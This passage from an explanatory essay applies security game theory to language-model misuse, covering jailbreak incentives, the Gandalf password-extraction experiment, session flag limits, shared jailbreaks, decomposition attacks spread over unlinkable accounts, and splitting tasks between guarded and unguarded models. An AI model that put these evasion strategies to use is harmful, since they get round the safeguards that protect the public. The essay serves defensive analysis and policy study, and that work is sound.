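Majumdar and Chavan start the game before any conversation, when the defender sets her budget for finding and fixing flaws. They contrast this with Han and Zhu's game, where the decisions are about individual prompts and replies.

Let *m* be the rate at which the defender finds a flaw before anyone exploits it, and *μ* the rate at which she repairs it afterward. The attacker gains *v* for each day he can use the flaw. A unit of search effort costs him *c* and finds the flaw at rate *r*. If he buys *a* units, his expected payoff is

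(*v*/*μ*) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*.

The first factor is what a successful attack earns before the repair, and the second is his chance of finding the flaw first. Majumdar and Chavan show that his best response is not to search at all if

*m* × *μ* ≥ *vr*/*c*.

Suppose the flaw is worth $1,000 a day, and a unit of effort costs $2,500 and finds the flaw in ten days on average. The right side is then 1,000 × 0.1/2,500 = 0.04. If the defender needs five days on average to repair a flaw (*μ* = 0.2), she can deter the attacker only by finding flaws within five days on average (*m* = 0.2). If she can repair them in one day, finding them within 25 days on average is enough to deter the attacker.

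Because the two rates multiply, fast repair can make up for slow discovery. If she falls short of the threshold, the attacker succeeds with probability

1 − √(*mμc*/(*vr*)).

When repairs take five days and discovery takes 20, the product *mμ* is 0.01, a quarter of what the defender needs, and the attacker succeeds half the time.

When discovery is expensive compared with the damage, the defender's best budget lets some attacks continue instead of deterring them all, and she may do best to add nothing to her existing defenses. Majumdar and Chavan illustrate these cases with numerical experiments that show how the formulas behave, but they don't test the formulas on real attackers. They also assume that the attacker's gain grows with each day of access, so the model doesn't fit an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer.

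### Defenses that react to a session

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, model the users whom Han and Zhu's payoffs leave out. A session is a series of messages from one person, who may be an attacker or an honest user. The developer chooses the defense that maximizes a weighted average, which in its simplest form is

(1 − *λ*) × (share of attackers who fail) + *λ* × (share of honest sessions with no blocked message).

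The weight *λ* is how much the defender cares about honest users. At *λ* = 0, she loses nothing by blocking everything. The attacks can change with the defense, as in a leader-follower game, but Pfister and colleagues measure what people actually do rather than calculate a best response or an equilibrium.

Their data come from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. In the fall of 2024, 15,448 people sent nearly 280,000 prompts. The researchers randomized the underlying model, the type of chatbot, and the order of three defenses: a filter for certain words, a second model that checked the exchange, and more detailed instructions to keep the secret.

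The defenses caught different attacks. When the researchers sent the last prompt of each session to all three defenses, only 14.5% failed against all of them. A final level combined the defenses and blocked a message if any of them flagged it. Everyone who reached this level had already beaten each defense separately, but only 3% to 6% beat the combination, depending on the type of chatbot.

Pfister and colleagues then calculated what would happen if the defense ended a session after a set number of flagged messages. With a limit of three, the combined defense would have stopped 75% of the attacks that no defense caught on its own, because the attacker had already sent three flagged messages before finding a prompt that worked.

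The limit has to allow for mistaken flags. Suppose a filter flags 2% of harmless messages, and an honest session has 20 messages. Suppose also that 5% of an attacker's messages succeed, 80% get flagged, and the other 15% fail without being flagged.

| Session ends after | Honest sessions cut off | Attackers who succeed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 flag | 33% | 6% |
| 3 flags | 0.7% | 17% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% |

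Waiting for a third flag spares nearly all honest users and still stops most attackers. This calculation assumes that flags are independent, but an honest user who works on a sensitive subject may get flagged repeatedly. An attacker who can open a new session starts over with no flags.

The 75% figure has a similar weakness. The players never faced a session limit, so they had no reason to probe more cautiously or save their best attempts. The figure therefore measures how the limit would have worked against past attackers, not against one who knows about it. The honest sessions were also artificial, because Pfister and colleagues built them by drawing at random from 60 harmless prompts they had written to resemble attacks.

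The instructions to protect the password also made the chatbot's answers shorter and changed their content, even for users it didn't refuse. A developer who counted only refusals would therefore underestimate how much these instructions worsen the chatbot for honest users.

### Allocating auditors, reviewers and models

Kim and colleagues apply security games to the people and organizations around a model rather than to its conversations. They propose three uses similar to the airport patrol program, which their coauthor Milind Tambe helped develop, but they don't test any of them in the paper.

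The first is auditing training data. Companies train models partly on people's judgments about which answers are better, and corrupting 1% to 5% of these judgments can noticeably change a model's behavior. The defender commits to a randomized rule for which judgments to recheck, and a dishonest annotator decides which to corrupt. Here too, the defender moves both before and after the attacker, setting the rule before the corruption and carrying out each audit after it.

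To set the payoffs, the defender would have to estimate how much each corrupted judgment would harm the finished model. Kim and colleagues say that noise, collusion between annotators and changes in the data make this difficult. The defender also has to choose a rule without knowing how much of it the annotators can work out.

The second proposal is to divide scarce reviewers, both human experts and weaker language models, among subjects such as medicine, law and coding. Each subject is a target, and the adversary is either an attacker who looks for poorly checked subjects or uncertainty about where the model will fail.

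Those two adversaries call for different plans. Suppose one reviewer covers two subjects, and an undetected failure does 3 units of harm in medicine and 1 in coding. This is the game with one guard and two targets, so against an attacker the reviewer should spend 75% of the time on medicine. But if failures are accidents and equally likely in both subjects, they won't become more common where there is less review. Reviewing only medicine then leaves an expected harm of 0.5 per failure, compared with 0.75 under the 75–25 split.

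Kim and colleagues name other obstacles. The payoffs should reflect rare disasters as well as average errors. Human and automated reviewers miss different things. Many tasks combine several subjects, so it isn't clear what counts as one target. There is also little data on how attackers choose.

In the third proposal, a company runs several models with different costs and abilities. As the defender, it decides which model handles each task, expecting attacks or failures where it has assigned a weaker one. People keep finding new tasks for language models, whereas an airport has a fixed list of terminals. The company would have to learn each model's risks while using it and reassign tasks in real time as those risks change.

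## Which assumptions of the model fail for language-model misuse?

The airport game has a fixed list of terminals, one attacker and one police force. Misuse of language models differs from it in at least seven ways. Most of these differences help the attacker, so a defender who relies on the standard game without adjusting for them will tend to overestimate her safety.

### Nobody can list the prompts

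In a security game, both players can find their best strategies by going through the whole list of targets. Nobody can do this with prompts, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word prompts. The attacker has to search and can't tell whether a better prompt exists, and the defender can't check that she has covered every prompt.

Limited computing power hurts the defender more than the attacker, because the attacker needs only one prompt that works. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, 2025) proves that for some language models, an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no filter with realistic computing power can tell from harmless ones. The theorem doesn't show that any commercial model is like this, but it rules out a general method for building efficient prompt filters that works for every model. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving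 Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, 2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments, where extra computation for filtering reduced the rate of harmful outputs, but the rate always leveled off above zero.

One repair is to describe prompts by the skills they combine. If an attacker has 100 skills to draw on, such as translation or storytelling, he can combine three of them in 161,700 ways and five in about 75 million. The list is finite, so theorists can analyze the game again. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) finds that the number of combinations gives the attacker a large advantage, and proposes misleading him about where the defense is weakest. The defender then concentrates her limited protection on the false weak points. In the model, this removes his advantage. The deception seems fragile in practice, though, because an attacker who can easily test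 prompts will notice that attacks on the supposed weak points fail.

### A thousand attackers

Suppose 1,000 people independently try to jailbreak a model, each with a 0.5% chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%.

| Each attacker's chance | Chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds | Average number of successes |
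|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.3% | 5 |
| 0.05% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 0.005% | 5% | 0.05 |

A developer who wants to keep the chance that anyone succeeds to 5% has to make the safeguard 100 times as reliable against each person. The same arithmetic applies to single requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. Such a model produces an average of one harmful output a day.

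Attackers aren't independent, because they copy one another. If the 1,000 people form 50 groups, and everyone in a group tries exactly the same thing, the chance that anyone succeeds falls to 22%. But sharing what works raises the average number of people who succeed, from five if nobody shares to about 993 if the first to succeed tells everyone else.

Attackers share jailbreaks with one another. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tracked jailbreak prompts across the internet and found that they usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached other websites an average of 23 days later. Prompts from one Discord community took 109 days, apparently because members had asked one another not to post them where developers might notice. Publicity gives more people the method but also helps the developer patch it. Selling access avoids some of that exposure. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok,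 Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a subscription chatbot that resells jailbroken access to Grok to criminals, who don't have to find or even see a jailbreak themselves.

The simplest way to fix the model is to treat the whole population of attackers as one attacker with a pooled search budget. A developer can estimate what this attacker could find by inviting many people to attack the system. Anthropic did this for an early set of classifiers, and the participants found one universal jailbreak.

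Another repair is to extrapolate from tests to the much larger number of queries that the model will receive after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates, for each test query, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer. It then measures how the highest of these chances grows with the number of queries, and projects the trend to that larger number. This suits queries that resemble the test sample, but the forecast may be too low for attackers who keep improving their prompts, because they aren't a random sample.

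### Harmless users pay for refusals

A two-player game between a defender and an attacker leaves out honest users. Some of the models described earlier include them, and base rates show how much their presence limits how strict a filter can be.

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful and a filter catches 95% of those. In 10 million requests, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones. The table shows the results for three false-alarm rates.

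| Share of harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 0.25% |
| 5.5% | 550,000 | 0.02% |

These rates come from real systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first classifiers of this kind raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that refused 0.05% of real traffic. Its first check uses little compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more thorough classifier. Blocking all of that 5.5% instead would refuse about 110 times as many requests.

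Suppose a stricter filter would catch 99 of the 100 harmful requests instead of 95, but block 38,000 harmless ones instead of 5,000. It would block 8,250 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it caught, so it is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request is at least 8,250 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If harmful requests were a tenth as common, that threshold would rise to 82,500.

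Attackers may well be rare in biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a later review of the contractor chats flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. After reviewers set aside those from Anthropic's own teams and from deliberate tests, 62 remained, and staff found no clearly concerning misuse among them. Contractors have assigned work, so the public may misuse models more often. In a CNN story, McPhillips reports that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts of possible biological concern in 30 days of activity.

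A developer can still choose to be very strict where one successful misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. An update in August cut the number of blocked biology queries by about 85%, but the model still wouldn't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design.

Two measures reduce the burden on honest users. Fable 5 hands blocked questions to a less capable model, so a user whose question is wrongly blocked gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic also plans to give verified researchers wider access, which would let it stay strict with everyone else. Verification in effect splits a population in which misuse is very rare into two groups that the developer can treat differently. It also gives attackers a reason to steal or fake a researcher's identity.

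### When does hardening one model only move the problem?

A language-model attacker can avoid one provider's defenses by switching to another provider or running an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), whereas someone attacking an airport has to contend with that airport's police.

Suppose help from a well-guarded hosted model is worth $100 to an attacker and costs him $30 to get, while a free model without safeguards gives help worth $60. He uses the hosted model, for a net gain of $70. If the developer raises his cost above $40, he switches to the free model, and further hardening of the hosted model has no effect on him. If the harm he does is proportional to the value of the help he gets, it falls by 40% when he switches.

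If the free model's help were worth 90, driving the attacker away from the hosted model would reduce the harm by only 10. If it were worth 100, hardening the hosted model would prevent no harm. So hardening merely displaces misuse when another available model is about as useful for his purpose. It prevents the most harm when the hosted model can do something no other model can.

Attackers have alternatives. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription service that its sellers offer as a substitute for jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Attackers may also switch between models from the same company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit copying, all of it involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more heavily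 guarded Fable or Mythos. This is consistent with strong safeguards driving attackers to other models, but attackers also had much less time to misuse Fable 5, which came out in June and was offline for most of that month.

*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) studies several defenders who each protect their own targets. In its basic model, the attacker strikes the least protected target, so each defender wants to be slightly better protected than the others, and together they spend too much. Whenever the game has an equilibrium, every defender protects all of its own targets all the time, though all the defenders would generally be better off with less protection. If damage can spread from one defender's targets to another's, each benefits from the others' protection and may spend too little.

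Developers of language models seem more likely to spend too little on defense, because most of the harm from misuse falls on outsiders. They may even gain from lax safeguards. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of invented dilemmas for testing AI models, includes one in which two companies negotiate a common standard. Each does best by quietly loosening its safeguards while the other stays strict, because it then wins the other's borderline customers. The scenario shows how developers' incentives could differ from those of airports, which don't profit from attracting attackers, but it isn't evidence about real companies.

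Defenders who share the same goal can also protect targets less well when they don't coordinate. In *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues give an example with three equally valuable targets and two guards. One guard can cover target 1 or 2, and the other can cover target 2 or 3. If they plan together, they can cover each target two-thirds of the time. If they draw their assignments separately, they sometimes both cover target 2, and the most coverage they can guarantee every target is 61.8%.

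With identical targets, joint planning is at most about 1.58 times as good as the best separate plans. The advantage of joint planning has no upper limit if the targets are unequal, or if the defenders plan one after another and each ignores those still to come, even with identical targets. In simulations of Boston's port, joint planning was on average up to 1.4 times as good as the best separate plans, and up to 3.3 times as good as planning in the worst order.

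These figures don't carry over directly to language models. Sending two patrol boats to one pier wastes one of them, but two companies that block the same request aren't duplicating work, because the attacker needs only one company that allows it. The model in which the attacker picks the weakest target fits better.

Proposed fixes put someone in charge of coordination. In *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* (2021), a coordinator reimburses defenders for some of their losses so that they concentrate on different targets. AI companies' problem is gaps rather than overlap, so they would need a shared minimum standard instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls for one and favors strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. But a national standard wouldn't cover everyone. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that 38% of the uncensored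 model collections it found were built on Chinese models.

### Harmful help from harmless requests

The Stackelberg model assumes that an attack is a single event, such as a bombing, that ends the game. An attacker who wants a harmful computer program can instead ask a language model for each part separately, and honest programmers may need the same parts.

The attacker can also divide a task among models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong, well-guarded model and the easy but malicious parts to a weak, unguarded one. The combination produced hacking scripts and other harmful material much more often than either model did alone. Each developer could therefore test her own model, find it safe, and still contribute to the harm.

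A provider who sees all the requests for one task can block the last one. To prevent this, the attacker can spread the requests over accounts that the provider can't link, and put the answers together on his own computer. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the provider's records would look the same if the accounts belonged to strangers who never shared anything, so no analysis of the requests can reveal the difference.

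They calculated the best that any provider could do. Suppose the attacker tries once for each piece, and his requests look just like those of harmless users. For each task, the provider finds the piece that harmless users request least often. Let *D* be the number of these harmless requests, added up over all tasks, and let *B* be the number of harmless requests she is willing to block. The lowest attack success rate she can guarantee is

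max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

If a task has three pieces that harmless users request 10, 20 and 50 times, the defender should block the first piece. Blocking it every time stops the attack and refuses 10 harmless requests, while blocking it half the time stops the attack half the time and refuses five.

Sun and colleagues collected 91 programming tasks that models refuse to do, together with 11,393 harmless requests for pieces of those tasks. Here *D* is 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of the harmless requests. If the provider may block only 1%, the formula gives an attack success rate of about 94%, even for an ideal defender who knows exactly what each request is for.

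The provider can do much better if harmless users keep returning through accounts she recognizes while the attacker uses new ones, because she can then be strict with new accounts. But this advantage disappears if the attacker can retry. If a task needs three pieces, each requested separately, and each request gets through half the time, he collects all three 12.5% of the time with one try per piece and 91% of the time with five. In the experiments, an attacker that learned only from which requests the provider allowed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach. None of the ten defenses tested stopped the attacks while keeping false alarms within the set limits.

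Those success rates apply to tasks that an attacker can split. Sun and colleagues started with 491 tasks and dropped almost half because the pieces didn't work or didn't fit together. They then kept only the 91 with enough harmless requests for comparison. The experiment doesn't show how many harmful projects outside programming can be split this way.

The suggested repairs all rely on something outside the conversation: reliable links between a person's accounts, a charge for new identities, or control over how people use the answers. Identity checks also have limits, because a provider can mistake an attacker for a legitimate customer. Anthropic's misuse report describes an attacker who used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

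### Weights that nobody can recall

The developer of a hosted model can change its defenses soon after finding a flaw, much as a police force can change its patrol schedule, and can even withdraw the model. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and forced the company to switch the model off for every customer. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

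No order could have done this to published weights, because deleting the original model leaves repackaged and downloaded copies in place. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, often in compressed form that runs on an ordinary computer. Three accounts or groups produced 52% of the 8,164 compressed versions, so action against a few distributors might slow the spread, but it wouldn't remove the copies people already have. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site took down one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others without safeguards stayed up.

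A developer who releases a model's weights can't revise that commitment, which hurts her defense. Attackers can search for as long as they like, and she can't monitor them, ban them or patch the weaknesses they find. If a safeguard built into the weights has a 90% chance of surviving each year, it has a 59% chance of surviving five years. A cautious developer would therefore decide whether to release the model as if its safeguards had already been removed. She can also wait until other tools can do the same things, when the release would add little to what attackers already have.

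### How bad is a jailbreak?

All the earlier calculations take the payoffs as given, but the June dispute shows how much two informed parties can disagree about them. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government treated this as a reason to restrict the model immediately. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. By that account, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, and it says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders can't fully compare the two cases.

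The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, honest programmers are being inconvenienced for very little protection, but if the government was right, the inconvenience is probably small compared with the protection. The case for the filter that refused 8,250 harmless requests for each additional harmful one it caught also depends on how bad a missed harmful request is. Someone who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a harmless refusal will reject the filter, while someone who thinks it is 100,000 times as bad will insist on it.

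Better evidence would help, but there is little of it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, finds that synthetic video and audio have clear uses in scams but that their effect on criminal business at scale is unclear. Even the attacker's purpose may be uncertain. The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists it had blocked partly because it wasn't sure what they were trying to do.

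Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks as a partial repair. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to put to use, and how easy it is to find. The sum of these scores gives a level from 0 to 4, but a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 whatever its other scores.

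The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be rated level 0 because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the payoff changes even though the model does the same thing.

Such a scale could help companies and governments agree on which jailbreaks to fix first. But it doesn't show how many refused coding requests would do as much harm as one level 3 jailbreak, and a developer needs an estimate of that to choose how strict to be. Unlike most of the other mismatches, this one has no consistent direction, because overestimating the harm of a jailbreak burdens honest users while underestimating it helps attackers.

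### A cautious bound or false precision?

Kim and colleagues defend the model as a cautious approximation because it assumes an attacker who knows more than real attackers usually do. Sun and colleagues instead idealize the defender, giving her more information than any real provider has. When she still fails, any less informed defender who sees only the requests must fail too.

Lou and colleagues are more critical of the standard solution because, with several defenders, it isn't clear which of them the attacker should favor when he breaks ties. They also show that the defenders may have no equilibrium, even if they randomize. *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (2023) finds that there may also be no equilibrium when each guard has to cover fixed groups of targets, though this problem disappears if guards may skip some of the targets in a group.

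The objection about ties matters less with one defender. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) tested the standard solution on a simulated network of 16 nodes. The defender's predicted payoff was −77.55, which she got only if the attacker broke ties in her favor. If he broke them against her, she got −78.87, a difference of less than 2%. By comparison, the decision about the stricter filter reverses when the harm of a missed request changes from that of 1,000 refusals to that of 100,000.

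The standard game assumes an attacker with the greatest possible knowledge and skill, which is a good reason to treat its result as a cautious bound, but that reasoning fails when the game leaves out some of the attacker's options. A game with 100 listed attacks, one attacker and one model is optimistic if there are really 1,000 attackers who share methods, combine models and write prompts that aren't on the list. The attacker's best result in that game is only a lower bound on what real attackers can achieve, however precisely the defender computes it.

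Results like Sun and colleagues' are more reliable than exact recommendations, such as guarding one subject 75% of the time, because they don't depend on a list of prompts or a guess about harm. They show which information a defender lacks, and that a better filter can't supply it. Exact recommendations depend on the payoffs used to calculate them. A developer can check how much the payoffs matter by recalculating with the highest and lowest estimates of harm that informed people defend. If the recommendation changes, the game alone isn't enough to choose a policy.
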